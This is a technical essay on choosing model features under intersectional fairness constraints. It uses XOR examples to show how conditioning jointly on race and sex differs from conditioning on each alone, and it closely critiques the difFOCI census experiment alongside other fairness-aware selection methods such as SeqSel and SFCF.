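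That loss of accuracy is welcome when the outcome is past discrimination, but it may not be in medicine. A record of menopause is nearly equivalent to being female and over about 55, and it helps predict who needs a bone-density scan. If age and sex are the sensitive attributes, joint conditioning could drop the record for the same reason as the sorority membership. A model without age or sex would then be worse at finding the patients who need the scan. The relevance test cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the joint distribution of the variables.

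### A feature that only joint conditioning keeps

In the example Y = X XOR A XOR B, the outcome Y is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1. Someone who knows X and A still has to guess B, which reverses the outcome half the time. X therefore gives no information about Y given A alone, and the same is true given B alone. Given both A and B, X determines Y and provides one full bit of information about it.

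In the identity, B gives no information about Y when the analyst knows only A, but 1 bit when the analyst also knows X. The change is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, all due to synergy. Williams and Beer use the same function, three-way parity, as an example of pure synergy.

In practice, such a feature would predict a good outcome in two subgroups and a bad one in the other two. Weaker opposing effects can also cancel. Suppose X raises the chance of a good outcome from 25 to 75 percent for Black men and white women, and lowers it from 75 to 25 percent for everyone else. Its relevance is still zero given race or sex alone, but about 0.19 bits given both. Effects are unlikely to cancel exactly in real data, but partial cancellation could make a feature look much less relevant than it is.

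Synergy can also arise when one variable helps to interpret another. In a simulation by Wollstadt and colleagues, one candidate feature was a noisy measurement and another recorded only the noise. The noise alone gave no information about the target, but their procedure selected it after selecting the measurement, because knowing the noise makes it possible to correct the measurement. Race and sex could similarly help to correct a test score if it were too high in some subgroups and too low in others.

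In the parity example, X alone gives no information about Y, so a model that receives X but neither race nor sex cannot use it. Joint conditioning keeps X, but X is useful only if the model also takes race and sex as inputs, which the engineer may have ruled out for legal or ethical reasons.

Some analysts look for such changes with regression. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes a draft rule from Colorado's insurance regulator under which an insurer would model its prices with and without race, then check whether the coefficients on non-traditional variables shift. Huang and Hooker applied a version of this test to quoted premiums from 34 Illinois car insurers. Adding an indicator for minority zip codes significantly shifted the coefficient on a measure of risk for all 34, and for 16 the shift also exceeded the threshold for practical importance.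 But regression can miss the kind of synergy seen in the parity example, where a linear regression without interaction terms gives X a coefficient of zero whether or not it includes A and B.

### Why the set of dropped features need not grow

A joint analysis can keep a feature that both single-attribute analyses would have dropped, as the parity example shows. Conditioning on more attributes therefore does not always make the relevance test stricter.

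Both effects can also occur in one dataset. Suppose each attribute has four categories, recorded as two coin flips, so that A = (A₁, A₂) and B = (B₁, B₂). Let V = A₁ AND B₁, let W be an independent coin flip, and let the outcome be the pair (V, W XOR A₂ XOR B₂). Conditioning on either attribute alone keeps V and drops W, while conditioning on both replaces V with W, leaving the number of features unchanged.

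In the census experiment, which measured relevance with a rank-based coefficient instead of bits, joint conditioning removed more features. This is a result from one dataset, and the mathematics of conditioning does not guarantee it. Adding a third attribute would not necessarily have removed still more features, since a feature that is irrelevant given race and sex may be relevant given race, sex and age.

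### A proxy that only the joint test finds

If X = A XOR B, then X = 1 for Black men and white women. Among people with X = 1, half are Black and half are women, just as in the whole population, so X gives no information about either attribute separately. But it narrows the four possible subgroups to two, which gives 1 bit of information about the two attributes together. Someone who knows X and a person's race can work out the person's sex.

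This is the checkerboard pattern from the earlier lending example, with a feature in place of the loan decision. When the outcome follows the same pattern, as in the table, both single-attribute tests are misleading. Given either race or sex alone, the feature provides one bit of information about the outcome and appears to be a proxy for neither attribute. Given both, it adds no information about the outcome and is a proxy for the pair.

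First names can behave in this way when the sensitive attributes are age and sex. American parents once gave the name Leslie mostly to boys, and later mostly to girls, so older people called Leslie are more likely to be men and younger ones are more likely to be women. Suppose an employer's applicants are evenly divided by age and sex, and the only ones called Leslie are equal numbers of older men and younger women. The name then gives no information about age alone or sex alone, but an applicant called Leslie cannot be an older woman or a younger man.

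The same joint test works on a model's outputs. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) measure violations of demographic parity as the mutual information between the prediction and all of a person's sensitive attributes together. For the original checkerboard lender, this measure is 0 for race alone, 0 for sex alone and 1 bit for the two together.

### Conditioning on an attribute does not remove it

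The last example in the table shows that a feature can be relevant without being independent of race and sex. Let U be a coin flip unrelated to race or sex, let the outcome Y equal U, and let X be a single feature that records U, race and sex. X passes the relevance test because it provides one full bit of information about Y, whether the analyst conditions on race, sex or both. It also reveals the person's race and sex completely.

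Conditioning on S measures what the feature X adds for someone who already knows S, but it does not change X. If the engineer keeps X, the model receives all of it, including its information about S. For example, a postcode may help predict how long an employee will stay because it indicates the length of the commute, but it also gives some information about race.

Whether this matters depends on the outcome. If Y equals U, an accurate model does not need the rest of X. Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, which gives each feature separate scores for accuracy and discrimination. The basic discrimination score is a product of three quantities, one of which is the information about the outcome that the feature and the protected attribute share. In this example, race and sex carry no information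 about Y, so the score is zero even though X reveals both.

That is reassuring only if the recorded outcomes are trustworthy and don't change. If the lender later trains on decisions by staff who favoured white men, the same feature gives the model all the information it needs to copy those decisions. A plain proxy test would have revealed this risk, although it cannot show that any model has misused the feature. Similarly, Huang and Hooker argue that if a classifier can predict race from an insurer's other variables, proxy discrimination is possible, but this doesn't show how much of it a particular pricing model contains.

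Features are often relevant to the outcome but not independent of the protected attribute. Khodadadian and colleagues scored five features in data on 5,334 Florida defendants, with race as the protected attribute and a new arrest within two years as the outcome. The number of prior counts had the highest score for accuracy and the second-highest for discrimination, after age. Dropping it would reduce the disparity in predictions but also remove the feature most useful for accuracy.

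Demographic parity can also fail when the sensitive attribute adds nothing to the prediction. In *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026) estimate I(Y;G|X), the information that group membership G gives about the outcome once the features are known. This measure swaps the roles of the feature and the attribute in the relevance test. In US census data, with sex as the group and an income above $50,000 as the outcome, the estimate was only 0.0008. Yet the average probability of a high income, estimated from the features, was 18 percentage points higher for men than for women. Sex added almost no information because the features already accounted for nearly all of this difference.

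People disagree about whether such a gap is unfair. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* that it need not be. In their example, a customer's expected claims equal a feature X₁, and a second feature X₂ affects only how much the claims vary. X₁ has a correlation of 0.1 with a protected attribute D, and X₂ has a correlation of 0.9, but D gives no further information about claims once the insurer knows both features. They regard a price equal to X₁ as free of discrimination, even though it violates demographic parity because X₁ is correlated with D.

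They object that under demographic parity this insurer could only charge everyone the same price, while a competitor whose customers happened to show no such correlation could keep using X₁. The objection about competitors is serious, but the insurer could also charge X₁ − X₂/9. This price is independent of D because all three variables are jointly normal and the two correlations cancel (0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0). Its correlation with X₁ is 0.994, so it loses little accuracy. But it charges some customers more and others less because of X₂, which is unrelated to their expected claims.

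## The census experiment in which joint conditioning removed more features

*A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective for Better Feature Learning* (Lehman Pavasovic, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, ICLR 2025) introduces difFOCI, a method for selecting or learning features. The paper is mostly about other uses of the method and reports the intersectional experiment in one small appendix table. In two census prediction tasks, conditioning on race and sex together made difFOCI drop every feature it dropped for either attribute alone, plus three more.

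### A coefficient built from ranks

The method goes back to a coefficient that the statistician Sourav Chatterjee proposed in 2020. To measure how far a feature X determines an outcome Y, sort people by X and write down the rank of each person's Y. If X determines Y, people next to each other in this order usually have similar outcomes, so the ranks change little from one person to the next. With n people and no ties, the coefficient is

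ξ = 1 − 3 × Σ|rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1).

If Y rises steadily with X among 100 people, each of the 99 gaps is one rank and ξ is 0.97. If X and Y are unrelated, the average gap is about 34 ranks and ξ is close to 0. The coefficient also picks up relationships that rise and then fall, such as employment by age, which an ordinary correlation can miss.

A relevance test needs a version that takes the sensitive attributes S as known. Azadkia and Chatterjee (2019), in *A Simple Measure of Conditional Dependence*, supplied one. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is

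T(Y, X | S) = 1 − E[Var(Y | X, S)] / E[Var(Y | S)].

T is the share of the remaining variation in Y that X accounts for once S is known. Suppose Y indicates high income, S is sex and X is occupation. If the variance of Y is 0.23 on average among people of the same sex, and 0.184 on average among people of the same sex and occupation, then T is (0.23 − 0.184) / 0.23 = 0.2. If Y has more than two values, T is a weighted average of this share over all questions of the form "is Y at least t?"

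T is between 0 and 1, and it is 0 exactly when Y and X are conditionally independent given S. T and conditional mutual information therefore identify the same features as irrelevant, but they measure the relevance of the others differently. T is undefined if S determines Y completely, as race and sex did for the recruiters who rejected only Black women.

Azadkia and Chatterjee estimate T from nearest neighbours. For each person i, let N(i) be the other person who is most similar in S, and M(i) the other person who is most similar in S and X together, choosing at random among ties. If Rᵢ is the rank of person i's outcome, the estimate is

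Tₙ = Σ[min(Rᵢ, R_M(i)) − min(Rᵢ, R_N(i))] / Σ[Rᵢ − min(Rᵢ, R_N(i))].

For a yes-or-no outcome, this formula reduces to Tₙ = 1 − b/a, where a is the number of high earners whose neighbour in S is a low earner, and b is the number whose neighbour in S and X is a low earner. If S is sex, the neighbour in S is a random person of the same sex. If 240 of 400 high earners have a low-earning neighbour when matched on sex alone, but only 180 do when the neighbour must also have a similar occupation, the estimate is 1 − 180/240 = 0.25.

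The estimate converges to T as the sample grows, for any data distribution in which S does not determine Y. It can be negative in a finite sample, because a useless feature may by chance lead to worse neighbours.

### From FOCI to difFOCI

Azadkia and Chatterjee used this estimate to build a feature selector called Feature Ordering by Conditional Independence (FOCI), which has no settings to tune. It first chooses the feature with the highest Tₙ. It then repeatedly adds the feature with the highest Tₙ given those already chosen, and stops when no remaining feature has a positive value.

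Choosing one feature at a time can fail when features are useful only in combination, as in the parity example. Azadkia and Chatterjee suggest adding two or more at each step if there is enough computing time. To consider all the features at once, Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues gave each feature a continuous weight and trained the weights. Testing every subset is impractical, since 20 features have over a million subsets.

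Training needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights, but a person's nearest neighbour changes abruptly. DifFOCI therefore replaces the neighbour's rank with an average of everyone else's ranks, in which person j has a weight proportional to

e^(−β × dᵢⱼ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between i and j. This is the *softmax* function, which is common in neural networks. The larger β is, the more the nearest people dominate. The experiments set β to 5, so someone at distance 0 has about 148 times the weight of someone at distance 1.

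Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues prove that this smoothed estimate converges to T if β first goes to infinity and then the sample size does. The theorem does not cover a fixed β of 5. They got similar results for β between 1 and 100 on two image datasets, but those tests used a different variant of the method.

The variant in the census table maximises

T(Y, θ⊙X | S),

where θ⊙X means that each feature is multiplied by its own weight. The weights start near 1. After training, difFOCI sets every weight of 0.1 or less in absolute value to zero, which drops the feature. A second variant replaces the weights with a neural network that turns the features into new ones.

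In a simulation with 2,000 observations, the outcome was sin(X₁) + 2 sin(X₂) + 3 sin(X₃) plus noise, and seven other features were irrelevant. Without conditioning, the weighted version found the three relevant features and gave them weights in the right proportions, so the method can work when the true answer is simple.

### Why difFOCI drops a feature

In the formula 1 − b/a, the count a depends only on the sensitive attributes, so training can change only b. It reduces b by finding weights that match people to neighbours with the same outcome. Race and sex are already part of this search. A feature that does not improve the matches makes similar people look further apart, so giving it a smaller weight improves the result.

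Unlike the relevance test I(Y;X|S), DifFOCI judges each feature given the sensitive attributes and all the other features. It may drop occupation because hours worked and schooling already lead to good matches, even if occupation predicts income well among people of the same race and sex.

The cut-off of 0.1 is also not a threshold on relevance. *A multivariate extension of Azadkia-Chatterjee's rank coefficient* (Huang, Li and Wang, 2026) lists two properties of the underlying measure. It never falls when an analyst adds a feature, and it stays the same under any invertible transformation of the features. With unlimited data and exact neighbours, dropping a feature could therefore never raise T. A feature would also contribute as much with a weight of 0.05 as with a weight of 1, because multiplying it by 0.05 is invertible. DifFOCI drops features because samples are finite and the neighbours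 are approximate, so its choices depend on the sample size and the training settings.

### The census tasks and the result

The data come from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a set of prediction tasks based on the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Ding and colleagues wanted to replace a dataset from 1994 that more than 300 fairness papers had used. The task in that dataset was to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000. In 1994, $50,000 was the 88th percentile of income for Black people and the 89th for women, so predicting a low income for nearly everyone in those groups gave high accuracy.

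Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues used two of the new tasks:

- **Income:** predict whether a person over 16 who works earns more than $50,000, from 10 features.
- **Employment:** predict whether a person between 16 and 90 is employed, from 17 features.

Both lists of features include race and sex. The paper reports that difFOCI dropped these features:

| Conditioned on | Task labelled "Employment" | Task labelled "Income" |
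|---|---|---|
| Race alone | OCCP | MAR, ANC |
| Sex alone | COW | MAR, ANC, CIT, MIG |
| Race and sex together | OCCP, COW, POB | MAR, ANC, CIT, MIG, SCHL, NAT |

The paper's two task labels appear to be the wrong way round. The task definitions of Ding and colleagues show which features each task contains:

| Code | Meaning | Income task | Employment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCCP | Occupation | Yes | No |
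| COW | Class of worker, such as private, government or self-employed | Yes | No |
| POB | Place of birth | Yes | No |
| MAR | Marital status | Yes | Yes |
| SCHL | Schooling completed | Yes | Yes |
| ANC | Whether the person reported one ancestry or several | No | Yes |
| CIT | Citizenship | No | Yes |
| MIG | Whether the person lived at the same address a year earlier | No | Yes |
| NAT | Native or foreign born | No | Yes |

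A method cannot drop occupation from a task that does not include it. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues could have changed the tasks, but they report 10 features for income and 17 for employment, the same numbers as in the original definitions. If the two task labels are swapped, joint conditioning dropped three of the eight other features from the income task and six of the fifteen from the employment task.

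The pattern is the same if the labels are exchanged. In one task, difFOCI kept place of birth when it conditioned on race or sex alone but dropped it when it conditioned on both. The same happened to schooling and nativity in the other task. No feature was dropped under single conditioning and kept under joint conditioning, although the mathematics allows it. But the correction matters for explaining why a particular feature was dropped, because a reason why schooling might not help predict income would not explain its removal from the employment task.

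The source of the data is also uncertain. The appendix first gives it as Alabama census data from 2018, then names California in describing the income task. The racial shares reported for both tasks, 62 percent white, 17 percent Asian and 5 percent Black, fit California but not Alabama, where about a quarter of the population is Black. Yet the reported sample sizes, 1,664,500 people for income and 3,236,107 for employment, are those of the whole country. Ding and colleagues found that fairness measures, and the effects of methods to improve them, vary greatly from state to state, so anyone reproducing the table would need to know which data to use.

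The table also lacks a column for no conditioning. Marital status and ancestry were dropped in all three versions of the employment task, so they may have been dropped whatever the sensitive attributes were. The paper does compare results with and without conditioning for two smaller datasets. In data on 395 Portuguese school students, conditioning on sex raised the number of dropped features from 4 to 11 out of 30. In a Portuguese bank's marketing data, conditioning on marital status raised it from 0 to 1 out of 20.

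### The effect on accuracy

Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues tested whether the selected features still predicted the outcome by using them as inputs to a logistic regression and measuring its log-loss on test data. Both versions compared here use one weight per feature. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Sensitive attributes | Loss without conditioning | Loss with conditioning | Implied error rates |
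|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student grades | Sex | 8.41 | 8.52 | 23.3%, 23.6% |
| Bank marketing | Marital status | 2.68 | 2.90 | 7.4%, 8.0% |
| Income | Race and sex | 7.65 | 7.92 | 21.2%, 22.0% |
| Employment | Race and sex | 7.81 | 7.97 | 21.7%, 22.1% |

The losses are strangely high. Log-loss is normally the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, so a model that always answers "50 percent" scores 0.69. The researchers probably scored yes-or-no answers as if they were certainties. In scikit-learn, the software library they used, each wrong answer then adds about 36.04 and each right answer adds nothing. The paper also reports a loss of 18.02 for one method on a toxicity dataset, exactly half of 36.04, which supports this explanation.

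On this reading, conditioning on race and sex lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in each census task. The paper says that both versions of difFOCI outperform the other methods, but on the income task, four of the ten alternatives had a lower loss than difFOCI without conditioning, and six had a lower loss than difFOCI with it.

A small loss of accuracy does not show that the dropped features were proxies, because the remaining features may have carried the same information, including any information about race and sex.

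### Predicting the sensitive attributes

A separate experiment tested whether difFOCI makes race and sex harder to recover. It used the neural-network variant, so its results are not direct evidence about the features in the census table. The researchers trained one network in the ordinary way, without the sensitive attributes as inputs, and another on features that difFOCI had learned. For each of these networks, they then trained a further network to predict the sensitive attribute from the final layer. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

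| Dataset | Outcome, ordinary | Outcome, difFOCI | Sensitive attribute, ordinary | Sensitive attribute, difFOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 90.1 | 89.4 | 70.9 | 63.8 |
| Student grades | 75.7 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 48.9 |
| Income | 81.3 | 83.0 | 66.0 | 52.7 |

The reduction is large for students, half of whom are girls, and predictions of their sex became no better than chance. Sixty percent of the bank's customers are married, so an accuracy of 63.8 percent is only slightly better than guessing "married" every time.

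The income result is harder to interpret because the paper gives only one accuracy figure, 52.7 percent, for two sensitive attributes, race and sex. If the figure refers to sex, it is close to chance. If it refers to race, it is lower than the 62 percent from always guessing "white". Either way, it doesn't measure how well the network can identify the intersectional subgroup. A learned feature that followed the checkerboard pattern would reveal information about the pair even though predictions of race and sex separately would be at chance.

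A plausible reason why the method often removes information about S is that race and sex are already part of the neighbour search, so features that repeat them do not improve the matches. But the objective has no penalty for keeping such information, and a feature can be relevant given S while revealing S completely. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues write only that the objective "heuristically seems to favor" solutions that predict the sensitive attribute less well, and they call the fairness study a heuristic example that is not their main contribution.

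Another variant does include a penalty, training a network on its usual loss plus a multiple of T between the group and the learned features, which is a kind of proxy test. The researchers tried it on chest X-rays from Stanford, with groups formed from race (white, Black or other) and gender together. Accuracy in the worst-off group rose from 50.1 to 54.4 percent when the penalty was added to ordinary training, but the standard deviations were above 3 points. When it was added to training that already gave more weight to groups with high losses, accuracy rose from 73.9 to 75.3 percent, with standard deviations of 0.4 or less. They did not test penalties for race alone or gender alone, so the experiment does not show whether combining the attributes helped.

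### Whether the dropped features were irrelevant

Among Americans of the same race and sex, schooling almost certainly helps predict employment, and occupation almost certainly helps predict income. The features in the census table therefore can't all have an I(Y;X|S) of zero. At most, they added little once difFOCI had the other features.

Even that reading does not fit every entry. The Census Bureau counts people as native if they were US citizens at birth, so the citizenship code, which separates citizens by birth from naturalised citizens and non-citizens, determines nativity. Yet difFOCI kept both features when it conditioned on race alone. Nativity adds no information once citizenship is known, but it can still improve the matches by increasing the distance between native and foreign-born people.

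The coding of the features may have had a similar effect. The paper keeps or drops each census variable as a single feature, which suggests that occupation was entered as one number, although it has about 500 categories. The distance between two occupation codes is a poor guide to how similar the jobs are, and place of birth, with about 300 categories, has the same problem. Either variable could therefore receive a low weight even if it would be useful to a model that treated its categories separately.

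The experiment may have treated race as a number. In the census files, 1 means white, 2 Black and 6 Asian, and the codes go up to 9. The paper standardises its inputs and describes no other encoding. If it used these codes, the reported racial shares would put Black and white people only about a third of a standard deviation apart. At a β of 5, the weighted average for a Black person would give each white person about 18 percent as much weight as each Black person. But there are 12 times as many white people, so they would make up more than two-thirds of that average, and conditioning on race would barely separate the two groups.

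If the researchers encoded race as separate categories, they would have avoided this problem, but many people would be tied at a distance of zero. The convergence proof assumes a single nearest neighbour, whereas the softmax gives tied neighbours equal weight. This is harmless for a yes-or-no outcome, because averaging over the ties gives the same result as choosing one at random many times. The two methods would give different results for an outcome with more values, such as income in dollars.

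### Whether the same features would go again

Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues ran each combination of settings three times and report how much the losses varied, but not how much the selected features did. In the table, they give one set of features for each condition, without saying which run it came from or how close any weight was to 0.1. If the weight for place of birth was 0.12 given race, 0.11 given sex and 0.09 given both, its removal would mean very little.

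In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network 50 times on the income task and measured the gaps in true and false positive rates between men and women. The gaps varied widely between runs, mainly because of the random order of the data during training, while overall performance was much more stable. DifFOCI also trains on shuffled batches, so its runs could have similar losses but select different features, although Ganesh and colleagues did not study feature selection.

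The settings may matter even more. Training used *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero whether or not the feature is useful. In one common version, each step shrinks a weight by the learning rate times the decay rate. The published settings for conditional selection give very different results for the two tasks under this version:

| | Income | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.005 |
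| Decay rate | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
| Passes through the data | 100 | 50 |
| Steps for decay alone to take a weight from 1 to 0.1 | 9,200 | 46 million |

With batches of 256 people and the nationwide sample sizes, each run would take a little under 500,000 steps. Decay could then remove any income feature that did not help, but would have almost no effect on employment features. The researchers chose these settings for low loss on validation data, not for stable feature selection. They also list only one group of settings per task. If they tuned the settings separately for race, for sex and for both, some of the differences in the table could come from the tuning.

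The batches also contain few people from small intersectional groups. If 5 percent of people are Black and half of those are women, a batch of 256 has about six Black women. Finding a good match among the other five, on eight or fifteen features, is mostly luck. The problem grows quickly with the number of variables. In Azadkia and Chatterjee's bound for continuous variables, the estimation error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the number of features and conditioning variables together. With eight features and two sensitive attributes, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. The bound is probably too pessimistic for census data, since many of the features have only a few values.

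Joint conditioning might therefore remove more features only because it leaves fewer people to compare. A feature with a modest effect could improve the matches among all women but worsen them among six Black women. Small subgroups weaken ordinary statistical tests in the same way.

### The criticism from statistical testing

Shi, Drton and Han (2021), in *On Azadkia-Chatterjee's conditional dependence coefficient*, examined how well the coefficient, Tₙ, works as a test of conditional independence. They favoured the test by assuming that the analyst already knows the distribution of the outcome given the conditioning variables. The test was valid and would detect any fixed dependence with enough data, but it was inefficient. In smoothly varying families of distributions, the best tests can detect a dependence that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows, but tests based on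 Tₙ cannot. Shi and colleagues recommend variants that use more neighbours as the sample grows, instead of only one.

Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues do not discuss that paper, but they answer a similar criticism by the statistician Peter Bickel, who showed that Chatterjee's original coefficient may have no power as a test of independence. They reply in a footnote that this does not affect their work because they do not use the coefficient for testing.

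The reply is correct that difFOCI calculates no p-values and makes no claim about error rates. As a training method, it can be judged by how well the model predicts. But the census table reports which features were removed, and anyone who takes a removed feature to be irrelevant is using the method as a test. Such a test would be least reliable when dependence is weak. The softmax averages over several neighbours, which may help, but the paper does not analyse whether this recovers the lost efficiency.

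An analyst could test directly, without difFOCI, whether schooling or nativity is related to employment within the subgroups. Race, sex, schooling, nativity and employment are all discrete. Azadkia and Chatterjee note that conditional independence is relatively easy to test for discrete variables, using the classical Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, but essentially impossible to test for continuous ones without unverifiable assumptions.

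### What could explain the three extra features

Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues suggest that the features removed only under joint conditioning "might contain intertwined relationships with the two sensitives". They call this an interesting direction for future research on intersectional fairness. Nobody appears to have published a replication or follow-up of the census result.

Their suggestion is plausible. Place of birth, for example, is related to race, and its relationship to work may differ for men and women. Race and sex together could then account for some of the information birthplace provides about income, as in the earlier example of overlap. Noisy estimates in small subgroups, or a weight that happened to end just below the cut-off, could produce the same table.

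Shuffling the sex column among people of the same race and rerunning the selection with several random seeds could separate these explanations. The shuffle would keep the number of men and women in each race the same but remove the column's relationship to the features and the outcome. If difFOCI still dropped place of birth, schooling and nativity when it conditioned on race and the shuffled column, the cause would be the smaller groups. If it consistently dropped them only with the real column, the intertwined relationships would be a much better explanation.

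## Other ways of selecting features with fairness in view

DifFOCI is one of several methods that take fairness into account when choosing features. Most of the others could, in principle, treat race and sex as a pair. But none of the six other feature-selection studies discussed here compares single-attribute with joint selection, so they cannot confirm or contradict the census result.

### Causal selection with SeqSel

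*Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who wants to add features to a dataset without making it less fair. The engineer supplies the sensitive attributes S, the outcome Y, the candidate features and a list of *admissible* variables A. A variable is admissible if the sensitive attributes may legitimately influence the decision through it. In lending, the length of the loan could be admissible. If women choose shorter loans and the lender approves those more often, the resulting gap in approval rates does not count as unfair.

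A model is causally fair if

P(Ŷ = y | do(S = s), do(A = a))

is the same for every s. The notation do(S = s) means setting S to the value s by intervention, as opposed to observing it. In other words, changing a person's race or sex while holding the admissible variables fixed must not change the prediction.

Nobody can run that experiment, and engineers rarely know the full causal graph. The algorithm SeqSel therefore uses only conditional independence tests on the existing data, in two phases:

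1. It tests each candidate feature against the sensitive attributes. It keeps the feature if the two are independent, either outright or given some of the admissible variables. These features form the set C₁.
2. It tests each remaining feature against the outcome. It keeps the feature if the two are independent given A and C₁.

SeqSel drops all other features. In the lending example, it would keep the size of the monthly instalment if this differed between women and men only because their loans differed in length. It would drop postcode if postcode were related to race and still helped to predict repayment.

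The second phase keeps proxies that are no use for prediction, on the grounds that the best possible predictor would ignore them. But real classifiers are not the best possible, and Galhotra and colleagues found that several features from the second phase contributed to their classifiers' predictions. They present this as useful for accuracy, but it also weakens the guarantee, which for these features depends on the classifier being optimal.

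A second algorithm, GrpSel, needs fewer tests because it tests features in groups, starting with all the candidates together. If a group passes, GrpSel keeps every feature in it. Otherwise, it splits the group at random into two halves and tests each half. With n features, of which k fail, this takes roughly k log n tests instead of n. On a German credit dataset, GrpSel took 81 tests, compared with 525 for SeqSel, but on one version of a medical dataset the reduction was much smaller, from 420 to 390.

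Fewer tests also mean fewer false alarms. In a simulation with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47 features and GrpSel fewer than five.

### An assumption that rules out the checkerboard

SeqSel's first phase tests a feature against the whole set of sensitive attributes, S. If S contains both race and sex, an accurate test would detect the XOR proxy, which is independent of each attribute alone but not of the two together. But the theory behind the algorithm assumes that no such feature exists.

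This assumption, called *faithfulness*, means that two variables are independent only when the causal graph has no open path between them, never because effects happen to cancel. The XOR proxy violates it. Race and sex both influence the proxy, so it has an open path to each, yet it is independent of each. Galhotra and colleagues also state a consequence of faithfulness, the composition axiom, under which a feature that is independent of race and of sex separately must be independent of the two together.

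Under these assumptions, separate and joint tests always agree. Real data may satisfy faithfulness and still come close to violating it. Suppose 51 percent of applicants are women, 51 percent are white, and race and sex are unrelated. The XOR proxy then equals 1 for 51 percent of white applicants and 49 percent of Black applicants, so it is no longer independent of race. But at the 1 percent significance level that Galhotra and colleagues used, a test against race alone would need about 29,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, while a test against race and sex together would need a few dozen.

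The same problem can arise among the features. Suppose two features together reveal a person's race but neither does so alone. SeqSel tests them one at a time and keeps both. GrpSel may test them together and detect the dependence, but it then splits the pair, finds that each feature passes alone, and also keeps both.

Another difficulty with several sensitive attributes is that the definition uses one list of admissible variables for all of them. An engineer therefore cannot allow age to influence a decision through years of experience but prevent sex from doing the same.

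The experiments did not test any of this, since each dataset had one sensitive attribute: race for medical spending and reoffending, age for German credit, and gender for the 1994 census data.

### Markov blankets for features that arrive one at a time

The *Markov blanket* of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, leaves the rest with no further information about it, so a model needs only the blanket to predict the variable. In *Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) use two blankets, one for the outcome and one for a sensitive attribute. Their algorithm, SFCF, is meant for businesses such as banks that keep creating new features to detect fraud.

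When a feature arrives, SFCF tests whether it is independent of the target, which is either the outcome or the sensitive attribute. If so, SFCF labels it irrelevant to that target. Otherwise the feature becomes a candidate, and SFCF looks for a set of other candidates that makes it uninformative. If it finds one, it labels the feature redundant. The candidates that remain form the blanket.

The basic version of SFCF keeps the outcome's blanket but removes every feature that is in the sensitive attribute's blanket or redundant to it. Unlike SeqSel, it makes no exception for proxies that someone considers legitimate. Two other versions are meant to recover some of the lost accuracy by restoring features that were redundant only because of a feature that SFCF has removed. One restores only features unrelated to the sensitive attribute, while the other restores features redundant to it. The second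 is risky because a restored feature may be informative about the sensitive attribute. For example, if postcode reveals everything that county reveals about race, county is redundant, but it becomes informative about race again once postcode is removed.

The results below are averages over five datasets, calculated from the paper's figures. *Equalised odds* requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and the gap is the larger of the two differences.

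| Features used | Accuracy | Gap in points | Share of features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.2% | 22.3 | 100% |
| All except the sensitive attribute | 78.5% | 15.1 | 95% |
| SFCF, basic version | 74.6% | 13.6 | 14% |
| SFCF, restoring unrelated features | 74.8% | 10.4 | 26% |
| SFCF, restoring redundant proxies | 75.4% | 12.1 | 46% |

Deleting the sensitive attribute achieved more than half of the largest reduction in the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. SFCF reduced the gap further but lowered accuracy by about four more points. In one dataset, the basic version kept only one of twelve features, and accuracy fell from 67.9 to 55.0 percent.

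SFCF accepts one sensitive attribute with two values. An engineer could run it once for race and once for sex and remove every feature that either run rejects, but this would not remove the XOR proxy. The proxy belongs in the true Markov blanket of race because, together with sex, it completely determines race. SFCF would miss it because the first test in each run would label it irrelevant to that run's sensitive attribute. Using the four subgroups as a single target would solve the problem, provided that the test can handle unordered categories.

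### Separate scores for accuracy and discrimination

SeqSel and SFCF either keep or drop a feature. The method of Khodadadian and colleagues instead gives it a score, which leaves the engineer to decide how much discrimination to accept for a given gain in accuracy. It starts with two scores for any set of features T:

- **Accuracy:** I(Y; T | S, all other features), the information about the outcome that would be lost without T.
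- **Discrimination:** SI(Y; T, S) × I(T; S) × I(T; S | Y), where SI is the overlap between what T and S reveal about the outcome.

They score each feature using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it raises the score, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The feature's final score is its Shapley value for accuracy minus α times its Shapley value for discrimination, where the engineer chooses α.

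That choice is hard because discrimination is a product of three small numbers and has no natural scale. The scores below are from the Florida data on new arrests, with race as the sensitive attribute. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Feature | Accuracy | Discrimination, in millionths | Final score if α = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior counts | 0.0361 | 5.05 | 0.0210 |
| Length of stay in jail | 0.0183 | 2.31 | 0.0114 |
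| Age | 0.0179 | 6.09 | −0.0004 |
| Gender | 0.0042 | 1.68 | −0.0009 |
| Charge degree | 0.0017 | 1.39 | −0.0025 |

An engineer who keeps features with positive scores would keep all five at an α of 1,000, two at 3,000 and none at 8,000.

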